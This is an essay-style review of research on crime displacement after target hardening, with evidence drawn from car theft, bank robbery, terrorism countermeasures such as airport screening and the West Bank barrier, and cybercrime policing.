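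A substitute target is an unprotected target that would serve the attacker's purpose about as well, so which targets count as substitutes depends on what the attacker wants. For the parts dealer, the closest substitute was hundreds of kilometres away, so an evaluation that looked for displaced thefts only in the surrounding streets would have missed them.

Gonzalez-Navarro's study may have missed some thieves switching to other models in the protected states. Before the programme, thieves took 3,873 cars of other models a year in those states. If all of the other 97 prevented thefts had moved to those models, the total would have risen by only 2.5 per cent. His estimate for this group is a fall of 8 per cent, with a standard error of 6 percentage points, so it cannot rule out a rise of that size. He also found no sign that thefts rose among cars of the same type as the protected models, such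 as other minivans. Still, the 18 per cent is best read as the displacement he could detect, and the true share may be higher.

### Guards outside Italian banks

Some Italian banks post a uniformed guard in plain view outside the branch during business hours. About 8 per cent of branches had a guard from 2000 to 2009. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2019), in *The Race Between Deterrence and Displacement*, studied this period using each branch's exact location, its attempted robberies and the years it had a guard.

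Banks hire guards where robbers are active, so a simple comparison of branches with and without guards shows almost no difference in robberies. Maheshri and Mastrobuoni therefore divided Italy into squares and compared branches within the same square. The estimated effect of a guard grew as they shrank the squares, then levelled off once the squares were about 25 kilometres across, which suggests that they had accounted for most of the local differences in crime. They estimate that a guard reduces the chance that robbers will target a branch by 35 to 40 per cent.

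Over half of that reduction moved to nearby branches without guards. In their preferred estimate, a guard lowers the yearly chance of a robbery attempt at his own branch by 3.4 percentage points. If there is one other branch nearby and it has no guard, its chance rises by 1.9 points, or 56 per cent of the reduction. If there are several, their method assumes that they share the same increase. Nearby branches that already had guards saw no significant rise. The margin of error around the 1.9 points runs from 0.2 to 3.6, so the share that moved could be anywhere from less than a tenth to all of the reduction.

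Robberies moved only a short way. The increase was detectable in squares a kilometre across or smaller, and too small to distinguish from chance in larger ones. This is consistent with familiarity decay, but it also reflects that any branch has the cash a robber wants. Italian towns usually have another branch a few streets away, so he has no reason to drive for hours as the Mexican parts thieves apparently did. Displacement was strongest where neighbouring branches had similar security apart from the guard.

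Earlier work by Mastrobuoni on robbers in Milan suggests that few bank robbers switch to other businesses. After robbing a bank, a robber chose another bank next 90 per cent of the time, although banks made up only 10 per cent of the victims of commercial robbery in the city. After robbing another kind of business, a robber chose a bank next less than 2 per cent of the time. Skill may explain this as much as preference, because a bank robber would have to learn afresh how to rob jewellers or supermarkets.

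The measured share of crime displaced was much larger in Italy than in Mexico, although the robbers moved much shorter distances. Both protections were visible, so the difference probably comes from how easily thieves could find other targets. A bank robber who saw a guard usually had an unguarded branch within walking distance, while a Mexican car thief had to cross a state border and bring the car or its parts back. Measurement may also explain part of the difference, since a shift in thefts to other models would have been hard to detect in the Mexican data.

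### Protecting new cars and leaving old ones

Coverage, the share of possible targets that carry a given protection, also affects how much crime moves. An early example is the steering lock, which stops a thief from steering a car without its key. In the 1960s West Germany put steering locks on all cars, old and new, whereas Britain later required them only on new cars. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for the Home Office, says the German locks sharply changed the trend in car theft because a large share of cars gained protection in a very short time. In Britain the locks slowed the rise in theft without stopping it, since thieves could still choose from plenty of older cars.

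Electronic immobilisers gave economists a better chance to measure displacement. An immobiliser prevents the engine from starting unless the right key is present, so a thief cannot start the car by joining the ignition wires. The European Union made the device compulsory in all new passenger cars sold from October 1998. Many manufacturers fitted it early, and the share of new Dutch cars with an immobiliser rose from about 20 per cent in 1994 to 100 per cent in 1998. But owners rarely added one to an older car, so thieves could still target millions of unprotected cars.

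Van Ours and Vollaard (2016), in *The engine immobiliser*, estimated that the device reduced car theft in the Netherlands by 40 per cent after allowing for displacement to cars without it. Without that allowance, the estimate was about 60 per cent, because displaced thefts raised the rate among the older cars used for comparison. The Bogotá researchers had to avoid the same distortion. Van Ours and Vollaard also estimated that preventing one theft required fitting the device in 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all.

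An earlier working version, van Ours and Vollaard's *The Engine Immobilizer* (2013), gives more detail about which cars benefited. It treats changes in the logarithm of the theft rate as percentages, which overstates the large falls. In ordinary percentages, the estimated fall is about half for the two cheapest classes of car, a little under 30 per cent for compact and mid-size cars, and 15 per cent for executive cars, though the last could be due to chance. Police investigators similarly said that people who took a cheap car for a joyride or to get home after a night out gave up more readily than professionals who stole expensive cars to sell.

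Thieves cannot see an immobiliser from the street, but in the Netherlands they could often guess which cars had one from the model or from the number plate, which shows roughly how old a car is. The Peugeot 205, for example, never had an immobiliser as standard, and the 206 replaced it in 1998. Cars made just before immobilisers became standard had lower theft rates than older ones, possibly because they looked the same as protected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard could not firmly establish this explanation. If it is right, the owners of those cars benefited from thieves' uncertainty, as American drivers without LoJack did.

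### How much coverage is enough

Immobilisers appeared in new cars at about the same time in many countries but took eight to fourteen years to reach half of all vehicles. Morgan and colleagues compared seven countries around the year each passed that point. The table shows the change in vehicle thefts recorded by the police.

| Country | Half of vehicles protected | Change in thefts, five years before | Change in thefts, five years after |
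|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 2000 | −33% | −41% |
| Scotland | 2000 | −31% | −35% |
| Netherlands | 2000 | −5% | −44% |
| Sweden | 2000 | +9% | −39% |
| Australia | 2000 | +9% | −46% |
| United States | 2006 | −2% | −34% |
| Canada | 2006 | −6% | −46% |

Thefts were flat or rising in five of the countries until about half of the vehicles had immobilisers, and then fell by a third to a half. At first, thieves switched to older cars. In Australia, where thefts kept rising until 2001, Morgan and colleagues conclude that displacement can cancel the gains for several years while enough unprotected cars remain. In England and Wales and in Scotland, thefts were already falling quickly, so reaching the halfway point made less difference.

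Immobilisers might prevent few thefts until many cars have them, because a thief can move on to an unprotected car. Suppose a thief looks at three parked cars at random and gives up only if all three have an immobiliser. When 10 per cent of cars have one, he gives up once in a thousand attempts. At 50 per cent he gives up one time in eight, and at 90 per cent nearly three times in four. Raising coverage from half to 90 per cent therefore prevents nearly five times as many thefts as raising it from zero to half. Stopping a thief who is willing to look at ten cars would take much higher coverage.

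The American figures fit this pattern less neatly. Morgan and colleagues estimate that half of American vehicles had immobilisers by 2006, but van Ours and Vollaard put the share at only about a third in 2010. If the lower estimate is right, thefts dropped steeply well before coverage reached half, possibly because American manufacturers put the devices in the most stolen models first. Farrell (2025) reports in *The great American car crime decline* that laws encouraged this from the late 1980s. Putting devices in the most attractive targets may reduce theft more than spreading the same number at random.

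Farrell found that theft of cars with immobilisers fell by 80 per cent relative to similar cars without them. Theft of new cars also fell before theft of older ones, as expected if immobilisers caused the drop. As in the Dutch data, if some thefts moved to the comparison cars, this figure overstates the true reduction.

He thinks the Dutch study makes displacement look more important than it was. It measured displacement for cars that got immobilisers between 1995 and 1998, when many unprotected cars were still on the road. By about 2010 almost 90 per cent of Dutch cars had the device, so thieves had fewer and fewer unprotected cars to turn to. That seems right for target displacement, and it explains why an early study can find more displacement than a later one. But for several years the owners of old cars, who tend to have less money than people who buy new ones, still faced a higher risk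 of theft than they would have without the rule.

Farrell also credits immobilisers with the whole American decline in car theft, and with most or all of the decline in other rich countries. Morgan and colleagues tentatively attribute to them between a quarter and a half of the fall in England and Wales. Recorded vehicle crime there peaked in 1993, when fewer than 5 per cent of vehicles had an immobiliser, and over the next few years theft of unprotected cars fell too. Burglary rose and fell at about the same time. Farrell replies that the riskiest British models had immobilisers from 1988, but that does not explain why thefts of cars without them fell, unless thieves had given up car theft generally. Morgan and colleagues' lower estimate seems safer for Britain. Both sides agree that immobilisers work and that displacement did not cancel their benefits in the long run.

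### When every target has the same protection

When most cars have the device, a thief finds few easier cars, but he can still change his method. In Britain, some of the remaining thieves began to break into houses for car keys or rob drivers of them. Morgan and colleagues describe these methods as more harmful, which makes this malign displacement, although far fewer thieves were involved than had once hot-wired cars. Thieves could also turn to vehicles that the device protects poorly. They can lift a motorcycle into a van without starting it, and from 1999 motorcycle thefts in England and Wales stayed fairly level while car thefts fell sharply.

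Van Ours and Vollaard point out another drawback of a uniform rule. If every new car has the same type of lock, every car thief has a reason to work on defeating it, and a single method works on a great many cars. Thieves took about ten years to find one, which was to reprogram a car's electronics so that it would start without the original key. According to *Organised Vehicle Theft in the UK*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, vehicle thefts fell for the 20 years to 2013, then rose by 75 per cent in about a decade, and thieves were using new electronic methods. Steering locks also lost much of their effect after a time.

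The immobiliser still prevented many thefts in the years before thieves learned to defeat it. Tactical displacement was slow because it required knowledge and equipment, whereas thieves could switch to older cars just by checking number plates.

### New houses in the Netherlands

The Dutch government also required burglar-resistant doors and windows in new homes. *Does regulation of built-in security reduce crime?* (Vollaard and van Ours, 2011) found no evidence that burglars moved to older houses as a result. This appears to contradict the results for cars, because the protected group was small, burglars can easily recognise a new house, and older houses contain much the same things to steal.

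Part of the answer may be that builders often put up new houses in whole estates. A burglar who fails at one door finds the same locks at the next, and has to go somewhere less familiar to find a weaker house. A car thief can usually find old and new cars parked in the same street. Burglars may also have moved to places the study did not cover. In a footnote about the study, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni note that criminals might go farther than a few blocks.

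Arithmetic suggests another reason. Suppose that one home in twenty is new, that all homes started with the same risk, and that the rule cuts burglary in the new ones by a quarter. If every prevented burglary moved to an older home, the burglary rate among older homes would rise by only about 1.3 per cent, which few studies could detect. The Dutch result is therefore good evidence that the risk to older homes did not rise greatly, but weak evidence that no burglaries moved to them. The test for other car models in Mexico had the same problem.

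### What makes displacement more likely

Taken together, the car and bank studies point to four conditions that make a protected target more likely to push crime onto others:

- Attackers can see which targets have the protection, or can work it out from something like a number plate or a model name. If they cannot, the protection tends to help everyone, provided that they know it exists.
- Close substitutes are available. Closeness depends on the attacker's purpose, so the nearest substitute may be a bank around the corner or an identical car two states away.
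- Coverage is low, so that an attacker who turns away from one target soon finds an unprotected one. This condition fades as protection spreads, unless the most attractive targets are the last to get it.
- Offenders can move, either because travel is cheap for them or because they have the skills, contacts and buyers to work in another place. Professionals generally have more of these than joyriders do.

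Even when most of these conditions held, some of the crime seems to have disappeared. The best estimates of the displaced share are about 18 per cent for the Mexican cars, a third for the Dutch ones and just over half for the Italian banks. The Mexican figure may be too low, and the Italian one is very uncertain. Displacement came closest to complete in Australia, but only until enough cars had immobilisers. Property crime in Bogotá fits the same pattern, since street thieves had many other streets to choose from.

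The conditions mostly leave out how badly an offender wants the target, because the data rarely measure it. The closest evidence is the difference between joyriders, who mostly gave up, and professional thieves, who stole keys, crossed state borders or learned to reprogram cars. Both groups, however, wanted money or transport and could stop when stealing was no longer worth the trouble.

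## Attackers committed to a cause: the evidence from terrorism

A terrorist group blocked by security is less likely than a car thief or a bank robber to give up, because it usually keeps the same political aim for years. It also plans its attacks and can wait months for a better chance. State attackers share all three traits, so terrorism is a better guide than burglary to how they would respond when security blocks them.

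The comparison between terrorists and spies fails because terrorists want publicity. Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, define terrorism partly by its purpose of intimidating a huge audience, and note that terrorists pick targets that look random so that everyone feels at risk. An airliner, a market or a government office can serve that purpose, so a terrorist group has many substitute targets. A spy who wants the design of a particular engine can get it only from the few organisations that have it, and he hopes nobody will notice. Target displacement should therefore be easier for terrorists than for spies, though both can change their methods. Newspapers report terrorist attacks, so researchers can count them, but a successful act of espionage may never be counted.

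### A group with a limited budget

The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler treat a terrorist group much like a firm with limited money and people. The group divides its resources between legal activities, such as propaganda, and attacks. If an attack succeeds with probability π, the group's expected utility is:

E(U) = π × U(W_S) + (1 − π) × U(W_F)

W_S and W_F are the group's wealth after a success and after a failure, with political gains and lost members converted into money, and U is the value the group places on that wealth. The group divides its attack budget so that the last dollar spent on each type of attack brings the same expected gain. If airport screening makes hijackings more likely to fail, a dollar spent on hijacking brings a smaller expected gain than a dollar spent on kidnapping, so the group moves resources to kidnapping until the gains are equal again.

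In this model, making one type of attack harder leads a group to carry out more of the others, whereas raiding its camps or freezing its funds reduces all its activity. Enders and Sandler conclude that governments should make every type of attack harder or cut the group's resources.

Attackers in the model switch methods because their budget is limited. A state that can afford several methods at once does not have to drop one to pay for another, and it may spend more if a defender blocks one. The model therefore probably fits a small terrorist group better than a large intelligence service.

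### Metal detectors and embassy walls

In February 1972 the American aviation regulator ordered airlines to screen all passengers, and metal detectors became widespread at airports in 1973. Landes reports in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* that hijackings then fell substantially and that the authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) studied how policies against one kind of attack affected other kinds. They used quarterly counts of transnational terrorist attacks, meaning those that involve people or property from more than one country, from 1968 to 1988. Their method, vector autoregression with interventions, predicts the number of attacks of each type from the recent numbers of every type, plus a variable that changes from 0 to 1 when a policy begins. If hijackings are then lower and kidnappings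 higher than the model would otherwise predict, the policy may have moved attackers from one to the other.

After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, assassinations and barricade attacks, in which terrorists seize a building and hold the people inside, rose. In the long run, fortifying embassies also reduced barricade attacks and increased assassinations. In their 2001 paper, Enders and Sandler explain that assassins attacked embassy staff outside the secure grounds. Because barricade attacks had usually injured nobody, this shift to assassinations was malign displacement.

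The 1993 analysis can detect tactical displacement in the worldwide total, but it cannot show whether the same groups gave up hijacking and took up kidnapping. The metal detectors also have a single starting date, so the effects of anything else that changed around 1973 could be mistaken for theirs. The data leave out attacks within one country by and against its own people, so a group that switched to those would seem to have stopped its attacks.

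### What the pooled figures can bear

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, went through more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven usable evaluations, which together contained 86 findings. The table gives weighted averages of these findings, as changes in the number of events per period, usually a quarter.

| Measure | Outcome | Average change | 95% range |
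|---|---|---|---|
| Airport screening | Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Airport screening | Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| Airport screening | All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 1.00 |
| Protecting embassies and diplomats | All findings together | −0.45 | −2.17 to 1.27 |

Lum and colleagues conclude that the good and harmful effects of airport screening cancel each other out. But the average of −0.96 depends on how many findings cover each type of attack. Suppose that screening prevents six hijackings a quarter and causes six extra kidnappings. If three studies count hijackings and one counts kidnappings, the plain average is −3, although the total number of attacks has not changed. The categories also overlap, since a kidnapping in which the hostage dies may count both as a hostage-taking and as an attack with deaths. The figures are good evidence that hijackings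 fell and some other attacks rose, but not of the net number of attacks prevented.

Lum and colleagues say they pooled the results "for illustrative purposes only". The studies covered different periods but often used the same incidents, and Enders, Sandler or their co-author Jon Cauley wrote or co-wrote four of the five on airport screening. The agreement between the studies therefore adds little independent support. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to crime prevention research, rates airport screening "Promising", but only for reducing hijackings. It also warns that none of the studies covers the security introduced after 2001.

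The embassy result is harder to interpret because Lum and colleagues' average combines barricade attacks with assassinations, bombings and even hijackings. They read the result as a sign that fortification does not work, but if terrorists had replaced barricade attacks with assassinations, as Enders and Sandler found, the average could be close to zero even though fortification had reduced barricade attacks.

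### Were the kidnappers the former hijackers?

Ronald Clarke and the criminologist Graeme Newman objected in 2006 that Enders and Sandler had ignored how much forms of terrorism differ in purpose and in the skills they need. They also doubted that terrorist groups around the world were connected closely enough for one group's kidnapping to replace another's hijacking. *The Situational Prevention of Terrorism* (Perry, Apel and colleagues, 2016), which Clarke and Newman co-wrote, develops the point about purpose. Hijackers in the 1970s mostly wanted to extract concessions from governments, while people who bomb airliners want to kill the passengers. The paper reports no sign that screening displaced hijackings to bombings of airliners.

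In their 2001 paper, Enders and Sandler defend the idea that terrorist groups around the world were connected, writing that left-wing and Palestinian groups trained together and that groups copied each other's tactics. Copying seems a weak defence, because it offers another explanation for the results. If one group's successful kidnapping inspired others, kidnappings would have increased even if hijacking had stayed easy.

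The objection about purpose is weaker against hostage-taking than against bombing. Like a hijacking, a kidnapping or barricade attack gives a group hostages to bargain with, so Cornish and Clarke's own theory of displacement would predict these substitutes. Assassination fits the theory less well because it gives the group no hostage, although killing a diplomat still brings publicity.

Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, came closer to following the attackers themselves by studying only groups that had attacked aviation before metal detectors were introduced. They examined whether those groups changed their type of attack, targets or weapons, and reported displacement in some respects and diffusion of benefits in others. Unlike the worldwide counts, their design can detect tactical and target displacement by the same groups. It would miss perpetrator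 displacement, such as a new group taking up kidnapping because hijacking had become too hard. Their mixed results count against the views that blocked terrorists always switch and that they simply stop.

### American targets after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent heavily on security at home. Later attacks in countries such as Indonesia, Turkey and Morocco led many people to think that terrorists had moved to places with weaker defences. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, tested one version of this idea, that attacks on American targets would shift from the United States to other countries. They applied the same kind of model as Enders and Sandler to attacks from 1994 to 2013, and found that attacks fell significantly both at home and abroad.

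They argue that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are fighting local conflicts and mainly attack non-American targets in their own countries. Only a handful have ever operated abroad. Tighter security in America therefore did little to disrupt most of these groups and gave them no reason to look for American targets elsewhere.

This is good evidence against one kind of displacement, in which attackers still choose American targets but in a different country. It does not show whether they switched to attacking other countries' citizens or to using other methods. The database also counts only attacks that someone began, so a group that kept planning attacks abroad but never began one would appear to have stopped.

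The fall can't be credited to hardening alone either, because after 2001 the United States and its allies also raided terrorist groups and froze their money. Enders and Sandler's model predicts that losing resources will reduce attacks of every kind, at home and abroad. The result is therefore compatible with their theory of substitution, though Hsu and colleagues present it as a rejection of displacement.

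The same three researchers later found, in *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020), that the share of attacks on American targets abroad that killed someone rose from 23 per cent to about 64 per cent after September 2001. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war, the rise was 18 percentage points instead of 41. They interpret the change as a backlash.

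The share of attacks that are fatal can rise without more deaths. Suppose there were 100 attacks a year before 2001, of which 23 were fatal. If 64 of the 77 non-fatal attacks stopped and the fatal ones continued as before, the fatal share would rise to 64 per cent. Better security might well have this effect, because it could discourage amateurs more than experienced killers. The study can detect a change in how deadly attacks are, but the shares alone do not establish that anybody switched to deadlier methods.

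### The West Bank Barrier

In 2002 Israel began building a barrier to stop suicide bombers from entering from the West Bank, a Palestinian territory under Israeli occupation. Most of it is a fence with sensors, backed by a ditch, patrol roads and checkpoints, and some stretches are concrete wall. Mia Bloom, a leading writer on suicide bombing, had argued that stopping Palestinian bombers required reducing their motivation rather than their ability to attack. The barrier tested this claim, because it could make attacks harder but would not reduce the bombers' motivation.

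Perry and colleagues used Israel Security Agency records of 17,706 attacks by Palestinians from the West Bank between 1999 and 2011, including 125 suicide bombings. Suicide bombings in Israel had become rare by early 2005, when only half of the barrier was complete, and later fell to zero. The decline mattered because from 2002 to 2006 suicide bombings made up less than 5 per cent of attacks in Israel but caused more than half of the deaths.

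The agency also let the researchers see its classified threat records. Warnings of specific, imminent attacks hardly changed between 1999 and 2009, and vaguer warnings increased slightly. If the records are accurate, the attackers remained committed even as they became less successful, which is strong evidence against the hydraulic view.

Perry and colleagues looked for two kinds of displacement. Israel finished segments of the barrier at different times, so bombers could have moved to segments that were still open. They could also have attacked Israeli settlers on the Palestinian side without crossing the barrier. The researchers found no general shift of either kind. Attacks did not rise near the southernmost segment, where Israel had built nothing, and on the Palestinian side both attacks and deaths fell about as much as in Israel.

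Perry and colleagues call the fall on the Palestinian side diffusion of benefits, and suggest that the barrier demoralised the attackers and freed Israeli forces to pursue them. Something else could also have been reducing violence on both sides. The Palestinian uprising that began in 2000 peaked in 2002, and suicide bombings started to fall before any of the barrier was in operation. In a burglary study, an equal fall in an area without new locks would usually make researchers doubt that the locks were responsible. The barrier's staggered construction partly answers this doubt, but the study has no separate control area. Perry and colleagues also accept that they cannot separate the barrier's effect from that of the patrols and raids that accompanied it.

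Their main finding does not hold for the segment that includes Jerusalem, which accounted for about 61 of the 89 attacks a quarter on the Israeli side before construction began. Attacks there increased in the long run, as petrol bombs and stabbings became more common. About 250,000 Palestinians live in and around the city, and many can move freely across the barrier line. Checkpoints made it hard for them to carry guns or explosives, but making a petrol bomb takes no special equipment. With Jerusalem included, the barrier's estimated long-term effect on the number of attacks in Israel is close to zero, though the estimate is very imprecise. Deaths stayed well below their earlier level.

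Perry and colleagues classify the change in Jerusalem as "adaptation", because the people who attacked with knives and petrol bombs probably did not belong to the organised groups that had sent the bombers. They have no data on who the attackers were. If the barrier led new people to attack in simpler ways, this would be both perpetrator and tactical displacement, although mostly benign, since these attacks tend to kill fewer people. In the study's one direct account of target displacement, Amjad Abidi, a commander of the militant group Islamic Jihad, told Israeli interrogators that the barrier had forced him and a colleague to change their targets.

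The analysis could therefore detect attackers moving their attacks elsewhere within Israel and the West Bank or changing weapons, but it left out the Gaza Strip. If an organisation such as Hamas had moved its efforts there, the barrier would have looked successful in the results.

### Why economists and criminologists disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Enders and Sandler counted every type of transnational attack worldwide, so an increase in kidnappings by any group could look like substitution, even though many kidnappers had never thought of hijacking a plane. Most of the criminologists asked whether attackers moved to similar targets, such as another stretch of border or American targets in another country. That narrower comparison would miss hijackers who began kidnapping diplomats instead of moving to airlines without metal detectors.

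Hsu and Apel found a mixture of displacement and diffusion, as one would expect if each side is partly right. In *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018) reviewed ten years of research and found much support for the situational approach, but said that researchers still needed to examine displacement and adaptation more fully.

Both groups nevertheless agree that hardening reduces the kind of attack it is designed to stop. Hijackings fell after airports began screening, and suicide bombings in Israel fell as the barrier went up. The evidence on embassies is thinner because it rests mainly on Enders and Sandler's own analysis.

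When attackers did respond, they more often changed their method than moved to a similar target elsewhere. Hostage-takers turned from aircraft to buildings and streets, assassins waited outside the embassy, and attackers in Jerusalem used knives. Most tests found no evidence that attackers had moved to other places. In Bogotá, by contrast, thieves with a sustained motive seemed to move to other streets. A terrorist's motive is at least as lasting, but his contacts, hiding places and supporters are usually local, and he often has a grievance against a particular enemy. He may therefore find it easier to switch to a new weapon than to move to a new country.

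A change of method can also come much later. Screening kept hijackings low for nearly three decades, until the hijackers of September 2001 found a way past it. They were a new group, and they wanted to crash the planes rather than bargain over the passengers.

Another reason a state attacker is likely to try a new method against the same target is that he has fewer substitute targets than a terrorist. However, the success of airport screening may be a poor guide to how easily security will stop him. A hijacker had to be on the plane, and in Landes's figures more than one in ten of those who tried from the third quarter of 1971 onwards died in the attempt. Courts sentenced the hijackers they convicted between 1972 and 1974 to an average of almost 30 years in prison. A state hacker can work from an office in his own country, where he usually loses only time if an attempt fails.

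## Target hardening against cybercrime

People who break into computers for money have the same motive as car thieves but work much as state hackers do, often in a different country from their victims. Their crimes therefore give some idea of how displacement works when offenders want money and don't have to travel.

### Clarke's techniques on a computer

In 2003 Smith and colleagues, at the Australian Institute of Criminology, matched twelve of Clarke's techniques with computer equivalents and suggested where each might displace crime. Their examples of target hardening include a firewall, which filters the traffic entering a network. For seven of the twelve techniques, they suggested that offenders would instead bribe, threaten or corrupt someone who already had access, such as a company's IT staff. An inquiry in New South Wales had found similar corruption, in which waste contractors paid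 council employees who could manipulate the computer system for dumping fees, and so dumped their waste free.

They also expected fraud to move towards weaker victims. Software that spots unusual transactions was too expensive for most small businesses, so thieves it kept out of banks might target those businesses instead. Other offenders might pick countries with weaker security or weaker laws. The man accused of releasing the Love Bug virus escaped prosecution in the Philippines because the law against hacking came into force only after the virus was released.

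All of these were predictions. Smith and colleagues wrote that there was no empirical evidence yet on the displacement of electronic crime, and asked researchers to collect some.

Later writers have mostly extended the classification. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives a digital example for each of Clarke's five groups. Automatic software updates raise the effort of an attack, and identity checks on money transfers raise the risk. Backups reduce the reward of ransomware, malicious software that scrambles a victim's files until the victim pays, because people who can restore their files have less reason to pay.

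In *Using Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) to Prevent Cybercrimes*, Ho (2024) sorted the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that many companies follow, into the twenty-five techniques of situational crime prevention. Ho placed 46 of them in the group that raises the effort a crime requires, including 33 under target hardening alone. Those 33 range from malware protection to cable security and the terms of supplier contracts, so the category is too broad to show much about which controls stop crime.

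Companies spend much of their effort on hardening, but criminologists have hardly studied whether it works online. A search that screened 1,788 articles for the inventory found only 53 that applied situational prevention to cybercrime, and only four dealt with raising the effort an attack takes. The search used criminologists' own phrases, such as "harden targets", so it probably missed many engineering studies of the same measures. But Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2023), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles and also found that most research used only a few of the techniques.

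### Experiments on intruders

*What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a factsheet from the Netherlands Institute for the Study of Crime and Law Enforcement (NSCR), counted only studies that measured cybercrime before and after a preventive measure and had a comparable control group. The qualifying studies all tested warning banners, short messages that appear when somebody tries to enter a system or website. Clarke's scheme classes banners as raising the perceived risk or removing an excuse, not as target hardening, so no study of hardening a computer met the standard.

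Most of the experiments used honeypots, which are decoy computers that researchers leave for intruders to find. Each intruder sees a randomly chosen banner, such as a threat that somebody is watching or a neutral notice that the site is loading, though in some experiments one group sees nothing. The banners had mixed effects on the number of intrusions, how often intruders came back and how many commands they typed, but they seemed to shorten visits. In a separate experiment, a deterrent message halved the number of visits to a website offering barely legal pornography.

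It is hard to tell from a shorter visit whether an intruder was displaced, because a decoy records only what happens on it. An intruder who leaves early may have given up or gone straight to another computer. A burglary study that watched only one house on a street would have the same limitation.

NSCR also counts a campaign against attack-for-hire sites, or booters. These sites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements telling people who searched for such services that the attacks were illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) evaluated the campaign along with other police action. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries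 continued to rise.

That is an impressive result for the money, but the advertisements were not assigned at random. The comparison also assumes that British customers mostly attacked British targets, because their attacks on foreign targets would have added to the rise elsewhere. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped, and that similar campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

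The evidence has changed little since the factsheet. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Brewer, de Vel-Palumbo and colleagues (2019) had already called situational measures by far the most common way of preventing cybercrime, but found it unclear whether they work. They left out laboratory tests of security software because such tests ignore how people and organisations use it. Ho was still calling for robust experiments in 2024. His own experiment asked 213 security professionals about hypothetical cases, so it measured defenders' beliefs, and offenders might behave quite differently.

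### What changes online

Familiarity decay, the tendency to offend close to familiar places, seems to make little sense on the internet, which some writers describe as having "zero distance" between any two points. Ife and colleagues say that cybercriminals can move their operations more or less "free". If a security company blocks a spam server's address, for example, the operator can change the address and carry on.

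Ife and colleagues think this goes too far, because people also have familiar places online. Offenders spot opportunities on the sites and services they use, and a site that few others link to is, in practice, far away. When police seized dozens of attack-for-hire sites in 2022 and 2023, Vu and colleagues recorded visits to the seized sites from 653,107 internet addresses. Three quarters of these addresses visited only one of the sites, and fewer than one in a hundred visited more than ten. The figures are only a rough guide, since some visitors may have gone on to sites that were still open and one person can use several internet addresses, but they suggest that many customers knew of only one service.

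A lack of skills or contacts can also keep offenders from switching to another crime. Counterfeit card fraud in Canada increased significantly between 1992 and 1994. Mativat and Tremblay, whose study Smith and colleagues describe, found that the counterfeiters were different people from the thieves who used to alter stolen cards, so the increase was not explained by those thieves changing methods. A newcomer to counterfeiting needed to know specialists, such as hologram makers.

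Online markets have since made it easier for offenders to switch to crimes they lack the skills to commit. Offenders can now rent tools and whole attacks from one another, and a customer of an attack-for-hire site needs hardly any technical knowledge. A cybercriminal can often pay somebody who already knows how to carry out a new kind of attack, whereas a Milan bank robber who wanted to rob jewellers had to learn how.

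Automation matters even more, because an offender who can attack everybody doesn't have to choose between targets. Ife and colleagues note that spam and ransomware groups attack huge numbers of targets and earn most of their money from the few attacks that succeed. Whether hardening displaces crime in these cases depends on what limits the offender.

Suppose a ransomware group's software finds 1,000 companies it could break into, and the group has enough people to extort money from 50 of them a month. If 100 of the companies repair the weakness, the group still extorts money from 50 companies a month, and the monthly risk for the other 900 rises from 5 to 5.6 per cent. The repairs prevent no crime, because the total falls only when fewer than 50 weak companies remain. Now suppose a fully automated fraud hits all 1,000 companies every month. The same 100 repairs prevent a tenth of the crimes,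 and the other companies are no worse off, because the fraudster was already attacking them.

Hardening a target should displace almost all attacks when the offender is short of time, and almost none when he is short of targets. A burglar is nearly always short of time, since he can't enter two houses at once. Both kinds of offender operate online, and the intended victim usually can't tell which kind he has turned away.

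Defenders often don't know that they have turned an attacker away. A burglar who fails to force a window leaves marks on the frame, and the police may record an attempted burglary. A failed probe of a company's network looks much like the harmless scans that reach every computer on the internet, so the company rarely learns who gave up or why. The decoys that researchers use to count denial-of-service attacks record the victim but not the attacker, so they can't show what an attacker did after being blocked.

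The catchment area is also harder to define. For a housing estate it is the nearby streets, but for a company with better security it could be the company's other systems, its competitors, its suppliers, or any firm that uses the same software. Counting attacks worldwide solves this problem, because displaced attacks cannot leave the area. But it leaves no separate control area, so researchers have to compare each period with earlier ones.

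### Closing attack-for-hire sites

Police campaigns against attack-for-hire sites are the best-measured case of displacement online. Unlike target hardening, they remove suppliers without making victims any harder to attack. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, call this infrastructural policing and trace it to campaigns against international drug markets. In Enders and Sandler's model of terrorism, cutting a group's resources reduces every kind of attack. Closing the sites should therefore cause less displacement than hardening targets, unless the suppliers can replace what they lost.

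In December 2018, police in several countries seized the web addresses of 15 of the largest DDoS-for-hire sites, and attacks fell for a few weeks. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) examined the same operation using traffic from a major internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary drop in attacks, and one service was soon running again under a new address. Collier and colleagues' 2019 study found that the large services that survived took over the closed ones' customers.

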